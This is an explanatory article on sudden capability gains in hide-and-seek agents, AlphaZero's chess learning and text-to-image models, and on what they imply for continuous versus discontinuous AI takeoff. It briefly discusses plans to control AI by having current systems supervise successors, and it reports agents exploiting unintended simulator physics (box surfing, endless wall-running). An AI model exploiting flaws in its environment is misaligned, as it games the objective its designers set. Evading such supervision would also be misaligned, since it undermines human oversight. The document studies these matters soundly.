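# Abrupt capabilities in game agents, multi-agent reinforcement learning and image generators, and what they show about AI takeoff

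## What is an abrupt capability, and why would it matter for takeoff?

An abrupt capability is an ability that an AI system lacks, or nearly lacks, for much of its development and then acquires quickly. Researchers have reported such sudden gains in language models, game-playing agents and image generators. Modern AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes these parameters a little at a time, so one might expect abilities to grow gradually too. The reported gains bear on a dispute about whether AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, will consist of modest steps or include a leap with no warning signs in earlier systems.

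Whether a capability looks sudden depends on how time is measured, as a simulated game of hide-and-seek shows. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of hiders and seekers in a virtual arena with movable boxes and ramps. The seekers needed roughly 100 million games to learn to use a ramp to get into the hiders' shelter. The hiders then needed about 10 million more to learn to lock the ramps out of reach. With the default settings, training up to that point took 34 hours. Measured in games, the new tactics came in quick succession after a long wait, but the whole process took less than two days, in a game that the researchers had only just devised and for which no earlier record existed.

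### Three axes

From here on, "jump" means a large rise in a measured ability when it is plotted over a short stretch of training time, scale or calendar time.

Training time is progress within one training run, counted in steps, games or episodes (an episode is one complete play of a game). Researchers track it by testing saved copies of the network, called checkpoints. Scale is the size of a training effort: the number of parameters, the quantity of data, or the amount of computation, usually counted in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. Each point on a curve over scale is a different network, trained separately from start to finish. Such curves often have few points, so a steep rise between two of them may not show what a network of intermediate size would have done. Calendar time is the date when the best existing system, regardless of who built it or how, reaches a given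 level.

These can differ widely. Suppose that in 2024 a laboratory trains a network with 8 billion parameters to solve sliding-block puzzles, and the network becomes the best puzzle solver in the world.

| Axis | What the laboratory compares | Puzzles solved out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | The 8-billion-parameter network after 5, 10, 15 and 20 days of training | 2, 2, 3, 64 |
| Scale | Finished networks with 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters | 40, 48, 56, 64 |
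| Calendar time | The best system anywhere in 2021, 2022, 2023 and 2024 | 46, 52, 58, 64 |

The network's ability jumps in the last five days of training, but a customer who sees only finished products notices nothing unusual. If the three smaller networks had finished at 2 puzzles each, the ability would also jump with scale. The calendar row would stay the same, because other laboratories had reached 58 the year before by other means. A jump by date requires everyone else to be far behind. If the best system of 2023 had solved only 10 puzzles, the 2024 result would be a jump by date even if the network had improved evenly throughout training.

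### Discontinuity and continuous takeoff

For jumps in calendar time there is a unit of size. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, counts a break in a trend by the number of years of earlier progress that it delivers at once. The calculation, set out in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, is:

size in years = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier progress per year − years since the last value

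If a quantity has been rising by 2 units a year and stands at 600, and a new invention brings it to 800 five years later, the gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Only five years passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. In the puzzle example, a record that had risen by 2 points a year to 10 and then reached 64 a year later would show a discontinuity of 26 years. AI Impacts notes discontinuities of more than ten years and calls those of at least a hundred years "large".

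Real cases vary enormously in size. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical trends updated until 2020, Eli Whitney's cotton gin put the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day 10 to 25 years ahead of trend. Nuclear weapons put the energy released per weight of explosive about seven thousand years ahead. Large breaks from a clear trend were uncommon. The group examined 38 trends, picked because they looked likely to contain breaks, and found ten events that clearly departed from an established trend by more than a century's progress.

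The size of a discontinuity is simple to calculate, but it depends on a judgement about the earlier trend. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest class of warship shows eleven discontinuities of over ten years between 1637 and 1876 if one expects linear or exponential growth, but none if one expects hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. The method also can't usefully measure the first appearance of a capability, because when a quantity starts from zero there is no earlier rate to divide by and the size comes out infinite. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities) excludes such first appearances as common and mostly uninteresting, since every new product is at some moment the first of its kind. A seeker's first use of a ramp would be excluded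 for this reason, unless it also raised some broader measure that people had already been following by enough to count as a discontinuity.

Continuous takeoff is the expectation that AI will reach superhuman ability without such a break, with slightly weaker systems arriving and mattering before stronger ones. The blog post *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) describes it as development roughly in line with an extrapolation of past progress, in which no single project gets far ahead of the others. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) defends a closely related view, arguing that people can usually build a slightly worse version of a thing before the thing itself. He expects world output to complete a doubling over four years before it first doubles within one, an economic test that *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* quotes in full.

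Christiano called this "slow" takeoff, and the name has misled people, because a continuous path can be very fast. In 2014 generative adversarial networks, an early kind of image generator, could make poor black-and-white pictures of faces. By late 2018 the pictures were nearly photorealistic. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* counts this as continuous, since each paper made a minor improvement on the last and used more computation. The researcher Tom Davidson forecasts a path that is also continuous but fast, with about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this with the face of Mount Everest, which has no breaks at the scale of a millimetre but is too steep to ski down safely.

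The distinction matters because many plans for controlling AI rely on current systems to supervise their successors. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that such plans could work even in a very fast takeoff if each new system is only a little more capable than its supervisors, but would probably fail if it is much more capable. A discontinuity would also make it easier for one company or state to gain what AI Impacts calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to overpower everyone else.

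Whether takeoff will be continuous is a question about calendar time. Jumps in ability during training or with increasing scale don't settle it, but they could affect the outcome. If an important ability appears only above a certain scale, the first laboratory to train a network of that size may suddenly have a system that can do something no earlier system could do by any method. A jump during training causes a different problem, because the network that developers tested last week may be materially different today, even if the finished product lies exactly on the industry's trend.

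### Emergent abilities in language models

Most of the evidence on abrupt capabilities comes from large language models, networks that learn from text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) supplied the standard definition, which calls an ability emergent when smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Performance stays near the level of random guessing up to some threshold of scale, then climbs well above that level. One of the paper's examples is a test of two- and three-digit arithmetic. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then did far better at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, in a model with 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA improved sharply only at about 10²³ FLOPs and 68 billion parameters, so the threshold depends on the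 model family and its training rather than on arithmetic alone.

This definition concerns only scale. It does not cover how an ability develops within one training run, or whether another kind of program already had the ability (pocket calculators could add long before GPT-3). It comes with the practical claim that nobody could have foreseen the ability by extrapolating from smaller models. The definition is still used, though *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents it with the objection that the suddenness may come from how researchers score the tests.

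Wei and colleagues surveyed only language models. These models share a network design, the Transformer, and learn from text by predicting tokens, and researchers score many of their tests without partial credit. Any of these features might produce the abrupt gains. Systems trained on other data and for other objectives can help show which features matter. If agents that have never processed text also gain abilities abruptly, then neither text nor token prediction is necessary. Image generators are a weaker test, because some of them also use the Transformer and token prediction and differ from language models mainly in what they produce.

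### How game agents learn

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behavior to earn more. In the hide-and-seek experiment, Baker and colleagues gave the hiders +1 for each time step when all of them were hidden and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite, and neither team was rewarded for using boxes or ramps. Each episode lasted 240 time steps. For the first 40% of them, the seekers were frozen so that the hiders could prepare, and neither team received any reward.

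An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Here the policy was a neural network that took in what the agent could observe, such as the positions of visible objects, and gave a probability for each available action (moving, grabbing, locking). A second network, the critic, estimated future reward. After each batch of play, the training algorithm made actions that had turned out better than the critic's estimate somewhat more probable, and the others somewhat less so. Training continued for hundreds of millions of episodes.

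The opponents came from self-play, in which an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. This keeps the opposition at about the right strength, since the opponent improves whenever the agent does. It can also produce an autocurriculum, a sequence of new problems that competing agents create for one another, as when a better shelter forces the seekers to find a new strategy. But self-play makes progress harder to see. Two equal players split the rewards equally however good they both become, and Baker and colleagues note that a team can discover a new skill without its reward going up. They therefore tracked the agents' behaviour directly, for instance by counting how many boxes the agents moved and locked.

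In chess and Go, researchers more often use the Elo rating, a scale on which the difference between two players predicts the result. If player A has a rating D points above player B, then A's expected score per game, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth ½, is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

In the Elo rating system, a player has an expected score of 0.5 against an opponent with an equal rating, about 0.76 with a lead of 200 points, and about 0.91 with a lead of 400. After each game, the player who did better than expected gains points and the other loses them. Only differences between ratings matter, so a program that climbs from 1,000 to 1,200 has improved against its former self as much as one that climbs from 2,800 to 3,000. The scale has no maximum at which progress must level off.

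### How image generators learn

Language models and image generators learn from examples instead of rewards. Training reduces the loss, a measure of how far the network's predictions fall from the examples. For a system that predicts tokens, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct next token, averaged over many tokens. If that probability rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the loss on that token falls from 2.30 to 1.61, although the network may still rank a wrong token first. The loss can therefore improve when the test score does not, and Wei and colleagues found tasks on which this happened in small models, whose scores stayed near chance.

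A text-to-image model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced Google's Parti, which does this much as a translation program turns English into French. One network, the image tokenizer, learns a visual vocabulary of 8,192 entries and uses it to convert a 256-by-256-pixel picture into a 32-by-32 grid of image tokens, each representing a patch 8 pixels square. A second network, a Transformer, learns to predict those tokens from the caption. Given a new prompt, it splits the words into at most 128 text tokens, encodes them, and then produces 1,024 image tokens one at a time, basing each on the prompt and the image tokens already produced. The tokenizer converts the finished grid back into pixels, and another small network enlarges the picture.

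The other main approach is diffusion, which Google's Imagen and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 use. During training, the developers add random noise to pictures and the network learns to estimate the noise. The loss measures the error in that estimate. To make a new picture, the network starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the prompt, until an image remains. Neither Parti's loss nor a diffusion model's has a separate term for whether the letters on a shop sign in the picture spell the right word.

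## How suddenly did hide-and-seek agents learn to use tools?

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained hide-and-seek agents that went through six phases of play over several hundred million episodes. Some tactics appeared long after they first became useful, then spread fairly quickly. The progress therefore looks less sudden if one includes the delay before a tactic appeared.

### The arena

The game runs in MuJoCo, a program that simulates how solid objects move and collide. Each episode has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine boxes and some ramps, and the walls and rooms change between episodes. Some boxes are long enough to block a doorway. An agent can move in any direction, turn, grab and drag objects, and lock them in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Each agent sees only what is in front of it with nothing in the way, and acts on its own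 observations and memory.

The first 96 time steps are a preparation phase, in which the seekers cannot move and neither team scores. For the other 144, the reward depends on whether the seekers can see the hiders, apart from a penalty for straying too far from the play area. Both sides train by self-play, so the value of any tactic depends on what the current opponents can do.

### Six phases

Baker and colleagues date the phases roughly as follows, counting episodes from the start of training.

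| Phase | Episodes so far | New behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | From the start | Hiders flee and seekers pursue |
| Fort building | 25 million | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them |
| Ramp use | 100 million | Seekers drag a ramp to the shelter and go over the wall |
| Ramp defence | 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there |
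| Box surfing | 380 million | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
| Surf defence | After box surfing | Hiders lock all the boxes before they build |

While all the agents run about in the open, a seeker has to move quickly and find its way around walls, and it has no use for a ramp. When the hiders shut themselves in a fort, a seeker can't see them however well it runs, so anything that gets it over a wall becomes worth learning. Once seekers can climb, walls no longer protect the hiders, and the ramps they could safely ignore become the most dangerous objects in the arena. The hiders can make the fort safe again by locking the ramps far away.

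The researchers expected the sequence to end there, because ramp defence seemed to take away the seekers' only tool. About 270 million episodes later, the seekers learned to ride boxes. They drag a box to a locked ramp, walk up the ramp onto the box, grab it and travel on it to the fort. A person standing on a crate could not do this, but an agent in the simulation can apply force to itself even when it isn't touching the ground, and a box it is holding moves with it. The hiders respond by locking every box during the preparation phase, since the seekers could ride any box left loose.

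OpenAI wrote in its post on the experiment that it had not known the environment supported some of these strategies. Box surfing therefore showed OpenAI something unexpected about the game as well as the agents. Even a perfect extrapolation of the agents' progress would not have predicted a tactic that nobody knew was possible.

### Long waits and shorter changes

The ramps were in the arena from the first episode, and the seekers had a reason to climb them from about 25 million episodes onwards, but they took another 75 million to learn to do so. The hiders then took only about 10 million episodes to learn to lock the ramps. The seekers faced locked ramps for roughly 270 million episodes before they began to surf, which was 71% of all the training up to that point. At the default run's average of about 3.9 million episodes an hour, the three intervals come to 19 hours, two and a half hours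 and almost three days.

The hiders probably learned ramp defence so fast because they had most of the skill already. Fort building had taught them to drag an object and lock it, and they only had to do the same to a ramp. The seekers had no such head start. To get over a wall, a seeker must bring a ramp to the right place, turn it the right way and run up it, and half of that sequence is worth no more than none of it. (A later section takes up rare reward as a general cause of plateaus.)

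All of these figures measure how much training passed before a new behaviour appeared. The width of a change, meaning the amount of training over which a new behaviour goes from rare to routine, needs a different measurement. Baker and colleagues recorded the furthest that any box or ramp moved during a game and how many of each the agents locked, with separate figures for the preparation phase. As the hiders learn to build forts, they move and lock many more boxes during preparation. When they turn to defending against ramps, they lock more ramps during preparation.

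The researchers plotted these statistics as averages over three training runs that differed only in their random seeds, with a dotted line for each run. Averaging makes a change look slower than it was, so only the individual lines can show how abrupt it was. Suppose the number of ramps locked climbs from zero to two within 5 million episodes in each run, but the climb starts at 90 million episodes in one run, 110 million in another and 130 million in the third. The average then rises in steps from 90 million to 135 million, taking nine times as long as the change took in any single run.

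Even without exact readings from those lines, the order of events limits how long hiders could have taken to learn ramp defence. They had no reason to lock ramps away until seekers began to use them, so most of the change must have happened in the roughly 10 million episodes between the two phases. That is about 9% of the training up to then, which is short enough to count as a jump in training time. The change was still far from instantaneous, because 10 million episodes contain 2.4 billion time steps, enough to fill thousands of the batches of experience from which the network learns. A developer who tested a checkpoint every hour would have had two or three readings during the change.

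The timing of these phases is uncertain. The intervals in the paper put ramp defence at about 110 million episodes, but Baker and colleagues also state that the default model, a network with 1.6 million parameters, needed 132.3 million episodes to reach that phase. They do not reconcile the two figures. The difference of 22 million episodes is twice the interval between ramp use and ramp defence, so the exact length of that interval is not very reliable. The waits for ramp use and box surfing were much longer, and would still be long after an error of this size.

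### Why the reward does not show the skill

A reader who looked only at the teams' scores would get a poor picture of all this. Let p be the share of the 144 scoring steps in which no seeker can see any hider. Leaving aside the penalty for straying, the hiders' reward for an episode is

144p − 144(1 − p) = 144(2p − 1)

and the seekers' reward is the same number with the opposite sign. Suppose the hiders' forts keep them out of sight for 75% of the scoring time, which earns them 72 points. The seekers learn to use ramps, p falls to 40%, and the hiders' reward drops to about −29 although they build as well as they ever did. They then learn to lock the ramps away and p recovers to 70%, for a reward of about 58. The hiders now have two skills where they used to have one, and they score less.

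Similarly, near the end of training, the hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered surf defence. Baker and colleagues suggest this was because teams of one or two hiders often didn't have time to lock every box. A flat reward is just as hard to interpret, because both teams may be improving at the same rate.

Other measures also have weaknesses. Elo ratings against older copies of the agents would show whether a team had become stronger, but not whether it had found a new tactic or improved an old one. Counts of moved objects track behaviour more closely, but the count can be the same whether a seeker drags a ramp to a fort or a hider drags it away. The researchers could recognise the phases because they also watched the games. Watching is practical for six tactics in one small arena, but OpenAI expects suitable measures to become difficult and costly to design as environments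 grow.

### What the sequence depended on

The autocurriculum explains the order of the phases well, since ramps become useful after hiders build forts, and locking ramps becomes useful after seekers climb them. The researchers also trained some agents without an opponent in the same environment, using count-based exploration, which rewards an agent for reaching situations it has seldom been in. These agents moved boxes to new places when the count covered only the positions of the boxes, and they had even fewer meaningful interactions with the objects when it covered everything the hide-and-seek agents could observe. Neither version produced anything like the forts, so movable boxes and a reward for novelty were not enough to produce them.

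Competition alone was not enough either, because the sequence of new tactics stops when one team finds a tactic the other can't counter. In early builds the arena had no boundary. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that the hiders learned to grab a wall and run backwards forever, hidden behind it, and the seekers could never catch them. The forts and ramps came only after the researchers had fixed this. The autocurriculum produced new problems for the agents, but people first had to adjust the game until each problem had a solution that the other team could find.

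Baker and colleagues varied the size of the teams, the number and shape of the boxes, the starting positions and the walls. With less variation, fewer phases appeared, and in some versions the hiders ended up running around with a box as a movable shield. Other design choices made training much slower, such as giving each agent its own lock instead of the standard team lock. During training, the critic normally has access to the whole state of the arena, including objects that the agent cannot see. When the researchers restricted it to the agent's own view, the agents learned to use ramps but progressed no further.

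Learning depended most sharply on batch size, the amount of experience used for each adjustment of the network, measured in chunks of ten consecutive time steps. With 32,000 chunks or more, agents needed roughly the same number of episodes to reach ramp defence, and bigger batches mainly shortened training time. With 16,000 or 8,000 chunks, the paper reports, training never converged. This is probably because layouts and team sizes vary so much that luck greatly affects the reward from game to game, so the benefit of an occasional well-placed ramp is hard to detect in a small batch.

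A plot of this result against batch size would resemble plots of emergent abilities in language models, with failure at 8,000 and 16,000 and success at 32,000. But a learner that merely became slower as the batch shrank could have produced the same results. OpenAI's post says only that the smaller batches did not reach ramp defence "in the allotted number of episodes", so we can't tell whether they would have succeeded with more training. The test also recorded only success or failure, and nobody tried a size between 16,000 and 32,000.

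Later work confirms the first four phases and shows that the time agents take to reach them is not fixed. *SRL* (2023), a paper on software for spreading reinforcement learning over thousands of processors, repeated the experiment with the same environment, network and training settings. Its agents reached ramp defence up to five times faster than the original ones. Part of the gain came from faster computing, but the fastest setup also needed fewer episodes, which *SRL* attributes partly to training on fresher data. With the same computing power but an arena twice the size, ramp defence took almost twice as long. Yi Wu worked on both papers, so the replication is not entirely independent, but it rules out the possibility that the original result was a fluke of OpenAI's software.

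*Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2023, with Wu again a co-author) reports a more direct test. It used a simpler version of the game, with two hiders, one seeker, one box, one ramp and a single room with a door. In ordinary self-play, every episode starts from a new random arrangement. The paper's method starts 70% of episodes from situations reached in earlier games, and favours those where the critics' estimates are changing fast or disagree with each other, because the agents still have something to learn there.

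The favoured starting points changed as training went on. While the hiders were learning to build forts, many episodes began with them inside the room, where they could practise blocking the door. Later, when the seeker was learning to climb, it often started close to the walls, where a ramp would help. All four phases up to ramp defence appeared in the usual order, with half the experience that ordinary self-play needed. The game and its rewards had not changed, so much of the wait before a phase seems to have been the time agents took to stumble into situations where they could learn the new tactic.

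Network size also had an effect, though the evidence is thin. VentureBeat, citing the researchers, reported in 2019 that going from 0.5 million to 5.8 million parameters made the agents 2.2 times as efficient in their use of experience, a figure that the paper's revised text omits. By that figure, a network almost twelve times larger needed a little less than half as much experience. Two sizes are too few to show whether the improvement between them was smooth.

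### How general were the skills?

The term "tool use" suggests that the agents understood what boxes and ramps are for. Baker and colleagues tested this by giving the agents five new tasks with the same kinds of objects and the same actions.

Three of the tasks mainly tested the agent's memory. In one, it watched objects move out of sight and had to count them. In another, it had to find a box, lock it and return to where it had started. In the third, it had to lock several boxes in an order it could learn only by trial and error. The other two tasks tested how well the agent handled objects, by having it place boxes on marked spots or build a shelter around a cylinder. The researchers continued training the hide-and-seek network on each task and compared it with a network trained from scratch and one first trained by count-based exploration.

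Agents trained on hide-and-seek learned somewhat faster and ended with slightly better results than both alternatives on three of the five tasks: locking a box and returning, locking boxes in order, and placing boxes on marked spots. They did slightly worse at counting. The shelter-building result is the most informative, because these agents had spent most of their training building shelters. They still learned the task a little more slowly than agents without that experience, and ended up no better at it.

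So the agents could place boxes precisely when hiding from a seeker, but could not readily do it for another purpose. OpenAI thinks the network had represented its skills in an entangled form that further training could not easily separate. It also conjectures that in the three successes, the agents reused what they had learned about perceiving the arena, not the skills themselves. The ability that appeared after 25 million episodes was narrower than "fort building" implies. The agents had learned to win one game, and the transfer results give little sign of a general ability to build.

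*AgentGarten* (2026) instead uses agents that know a good deal about tools before they play. They run on a foundation model, a large network trained on a vast amount of material from the web. One hider prepares the scene and then hands over to one seeker. Each sees only computer-generated pictures from its own viewpoint, with no coordinates, and acts by writing short programs. After every round of five games, each side reviews its failures and records lessons in notes that it can consult in later rounds.

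The hiders built a shelter from panels by round 4, within about 20 games, and the seekers used a ramp to cross a wall by round 10, within about 50. One seeker jumped from its ramp and fell short, then moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again. The 2019 agents could learn from a failure like that only through many small adjustments to their network over a huge number of games.

*AgentGarten* compares these figures with the 25 million and 100 million episodes of the original experiment, but warns that they do not give a direct ratio of efficiency. The older agents began with random networks and had to learn even how objects move, though they were given exact positions. The paper's abstract is less careful and contrasts 4 rounds with "millions". A model trained on the web may also have read about the 2019 tactics, in which case it would have partly recalled them. The dates come from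 a single recorded run and mark when a behaviour first appeared, so they show how long the agents took to find a tactic but not how quickly it became routine. With those reservations, the seekers in 2019 seem to have taken so long mostly because they started without any knowledge of ramps or walls.

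## Did AlphaZero acquire chess concepts all at once?

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the laboratory DeepMind, also learned from scratch. Its developers gave it the rules of chess but no human games, and it became stronger than any human player by playing against itself. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) tracked when its neural network came to represent concepts that human players use, such as king safety, over a million training steps. Many of these concepts became detectable within the first few per cent of training, but some appeared before others, and the network kept refining its play long afterwards.

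### Network, search and self-play

AlphaZero has two parts, a neural network and a search procedure. The network takes in the current position and the seven before it, and passes them through 20 blocks of computation. Each block produces 16,384 numbers, called activations, 256 for each square of the board. The network uses the last block's activations to compute a policy, which is a probability for every possible move, and a value, which is a forecast of the game's result between −1 and 1.

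The search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, uses the network to look ahead. Each simulation follows a line of moves from the current position, favouring moves the network rates as probable or that did well in earlier simulations. When the line reaches a position new to the search, the network estimates its value, and the estimate counts towards every move on the line. In training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations before each move. The moves the search visits most often tend to be slightly better than those the network would have picked alone.

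The network learns from these self-play games by trying to predict what the search chose and who won. For each position, the loss is

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a)

plus a small penalty on large parameters. Here z is the result of the game and v is the network's forecast of it. For each move a, p(a) is the probability that the network gave it, and π(a) is the probability that the search gave it. The first term improves the forecasts, and the second pulls the policy towards the search. A better network makes the search stronger, and the stronger search gives the network better moves to imitate.

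In the run that McGrath and colleagues studied, each training step used 4,096 positions drawn from the latest million in self-play. Every 1,000 steps, a newer copy of the network took over the self-play games, and the researchers saved a checkpoint.

### Reading concepts from the network

AlphaZero's training loss has no term for king safety or any other human concept. McGrath and colleagues tested whether the network represented such concepts anyway by using probes, which are simple models trained to predict a concept from a network's activations.

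The researchers defined each concept as a calculation on a chess position. They took 93 from Stockfish 8, a strong conventional chess program whose evaluation formula has separate terms for things like material (the total worth of a side's pieces), mobility and threats. They wrote another 116 themselves, such as whether a player can capture the enemy queen. Using up to 100,000 positions from human games, they trained a separate probe for each concept at each block and checkpoint. For a concept measured on a scale, the prediction was a weighted sum of activations:

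predicted concept = w · z + b

In this formula, z is the block's activations, w is the probe's weights and b is a constant. Training included a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero, so each probe could use only a small part of the block. Without such a limit, a probe might compute the concept itself rather than detect it in the network.

The score came from 30,000 positions that the probe had not seen:

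r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² ÷ Σ(c − c̄)²

where c is the true value of the concept in a position, ĉ is the probe's prediction and c̄ is the average true value. Suppose a concept has the values 0, 2 and 4 in three positions, and the probe predicts 1, 2 and 3. The squared errors add up to 2 and the squared distances from the average to 8, so r² is 0.75. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always gives the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers rescaled accuracy so that random guessing scores 0. Both scores give partial credit, unlike many of the tests on which language models seem to improve abruptly.

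Two controls made the scores easier to interpret. In one, the probe had to predict random numbers, which tested whether it could fit any target. In the other, it worked from the raw board instead of the network's activations. This second control matters because the board already contains all the information about a position, and the network can only make it easier to read. For instance, probes could read each player's piece count from the raw board, so a high score on that concept is not evidence of learning. The difference between the two players' counts, however, became readable only as the network trained.

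McGrath and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, predicting the network's forecast from a handful of concepts:

predicted forecast = tanh(w · c + b)

The function tanh squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1. If material gets a large weight, the network's forecasts closely follow the balance of pieces. The researchers repeated the calculation at successive checkpoints to see how the weights changed.

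### Material first, then openings

| Training steps | Share of the run | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 30,000 | 1% to 3% | The network's forecasts come to depend on material |
| From about 32,000 | 3.2% | Probe scores rise for many concepts, and king safety and threats begin to affect the forecasts |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | 2.5% to 6% | The policy adopts standard opening moves |
| By about 128,000 | 12.8% | Many probe scores level off, and the weights of the pieces approach the values in chess textbooks |
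| Up to 1,000,000 | 100% | Opening play changes slowly |

These dates are approximate. McGrath and colleagues say in one place that mobility starts to influence the forecasts at 32,000 steps or later, and in another that it does so in the same period as material.

The most striking change was in the openings. For the first 25,000 steps, the policy spread its probability almost evenly over White's 20 possible first moves, including some very poor ones. Then the probability of two popular moves, 1.e4 and 1.d4, which advance the king's pawn or the queen's pawn two squares, rose quickly. The network fully adopted 1.e4 within a window of 10,000 steps, or 1% of the run. The combined probability of Black's four most common replies to 1.e4 rose from 20%, the share expected if all 20 replies were equally likely, to 80% by about 60,000 steps. After 1.e4 e5, the policy briefly took up 2.d4 as well as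 2.Nf3, then dropped 2.d4.

McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero had to learn roughly what the pieces are worth before it could learn good openings, because a sensible first move brings little advantage to a player who doesn't know this. A well-placed pawn is little help to someone who will give away a rook on move ten. In hide-and-seek, ramp use depended on fort building in a similar way, but AlphaZero needed both skills in one player.

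After the rapid changes, the policy still did not settle on a single opening. At the end of training, its first moves were about as varied as a choice among seven or eight equally likely moves. AlphaZero's range of first moves narrowed during training, whereas human players broadened theirs over the centuries. Nearly all recorded games from before 1800 begin with 1.e4.

### Games between checkpoints

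Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the paper, examined play from the same period. Before he saw the other results, he reviewed 100 randomly chosen games from each of three pairings of checkpoints. In his view, AlphaZero evaluated material crudely at 16,000 steps and often lost pieces through bad exchanges. The 32,000-step version evaluated material well and exploited these mistakes. The 64,000-step version was somewhat better at everything, especially king safety. By 128,000 steps, AlphaZero predicted much more reliably which attacks would succeed, and it sometimes won by accepting a sacrificed piece and then defending well.

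Kramnik's account matches the analysis of the forecasts, in which material also came before king safety. He also had the impression that AlphaZero learned tactics (short sequences that win material or give checkmate) before positional play, which depends on longer plans. To test this, he chose ten tactical and ten positional openings, and the researchers ran 1,000 games from each set at about a second per move.

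| Checkpoints | Openings | Later version won | Drawn | Later version lost | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 and 64,000 steps | Tactical | 82.3% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 365 |
| 32,000 and 64,000 steps | Positional | 76.6% | 22.2% | 1.2% | 343 |
| 64,000 and 128,000 steps | Tactical | 53.7% | 33.8% | 12.5% | 152 |
| 64,000 and 128,000 steps | Positional | 37.8% | 58.4% | 3.8% | 123 |

The gaps were a little larger in the tactical openings, which McGrath and colleagues treat as only circumstantial support for Kramnik's idea. The two periods differed much more. Averaged over both kinds of opening, AlphaZero gained about 11 Elo points per thousand steps in the first period and about 2 in the second. Its strength therefore rose quickly while it learned the standard openings and more slowly afterwards. The researchers did not play these matches between the versions at 16,000 and 32,000 steps,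 so we cannot tell from the Elo figures whether strength jumped when the network learned about material.

### How sudden was the change?

The figure of 1% for the adoption of 1.e4 makes the change sound more abrupt than it was. McGrath and colleagues call the length of the run arbitrary. If they had stopped at 128,000 steps, the same change would have taken up 8% of training. If the change began at 25,000 steps, it took up more than a quarter of all the training up to its end, whereas ramp defence in hide-and-seek took about 9% by the same measure. It also spanned ten checkpoints and some 41 million training examples (many of them repeats), so anyone following the run could have watched the probability of 1.e4 climb. The change still counts as a jump when measured in training time, because the policy had hardly favoured any first move for the previous 25,000 steps.

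The probes give a coarser picture because they were run on checkpoints at roughly doubling intervals, such as 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 steps. If one concept begins to form at 18,000 steps and another at 30,000, both will first show improvement at 32,000. This spacing may account for some of the apparent agreement in when concepts form.

The choice of axis also affects how steep a rise looks. The probe score for Stockfish's total evaluation was very low early in training, began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps and levelled off at 128,000. On a logarithmic axis, which gives each doubling of training steps the same width, the rise spans three doublings. On a linear axis covering the whole run, it takes up about a ninth of the width and is followed by a long plateau.

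The timing also depended on the training settings. McGrath and colleagues expect that the openings would have appeared earlier or later if the self-play network had changed at a different rate, though they did not study settings that produced much weaker players. They rule out the million positions from random games at the start of the run as the cause of the delay. At 4,096 positions per step, training gets through a million in fewer than 250 steps, and by step 25,000 a newer network had taken over self-play 25 times.

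The training settings may also explain part of the later slowdown. The learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the network, was cut to a tenth of its initial value at 100,000 steps. Many probe scores levelled off soon afterwards, and the cut came in the middle of the second period in the Elo matches. Without a run that kept the higher rate, we can't tell how much of the slowdown came from the cut rather than from the difficulty of what remained to be learned.

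The timing was repeatable when the settings were fixed. A second run with a different random seed gave very similar probe results, and AlphaZero also adopted standard openings rapidly in other runs. The researchers plotted the runs separately, so averaging did not make the change look more gradual.

Training runs with different random seeds differed more in which moves they preferred. In the Ruy Lopez, an opening that begins 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5, Black has two main replies that chess theorists consider about equally good. Two of the four trained networks gave 3...Nf6, the Berlin Defence, probabilities of 89% and 93%. The other two gave 3...a6 86% and 89%. Someone who had watched one run could have predicted roughly when the next would learn its openings, but not which defence it would prefer.

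### Having a concept and using it

The dates from the probes depend on what a probe can detect. A high score shows that the activations correlate with the concept, but the probe may have found something else that usually accompanies it. Even if the network represents the concept, it may not use it to choose moves. No value of r² clearly marks the point at which a concept becomes present.

Low scores are difficult to interpret as well. Suppose the network has a separate activation for each square on which the enemy queen might be open to capture. A probe limited to a few activations will cover the squares where queens most often stand and miss the others, even though the network represents them all. Scores can also be low when a concept involves judgement. Stockfish's score for threats depends on how much weight it gives each one, and AlphaZero may weigh them differently.

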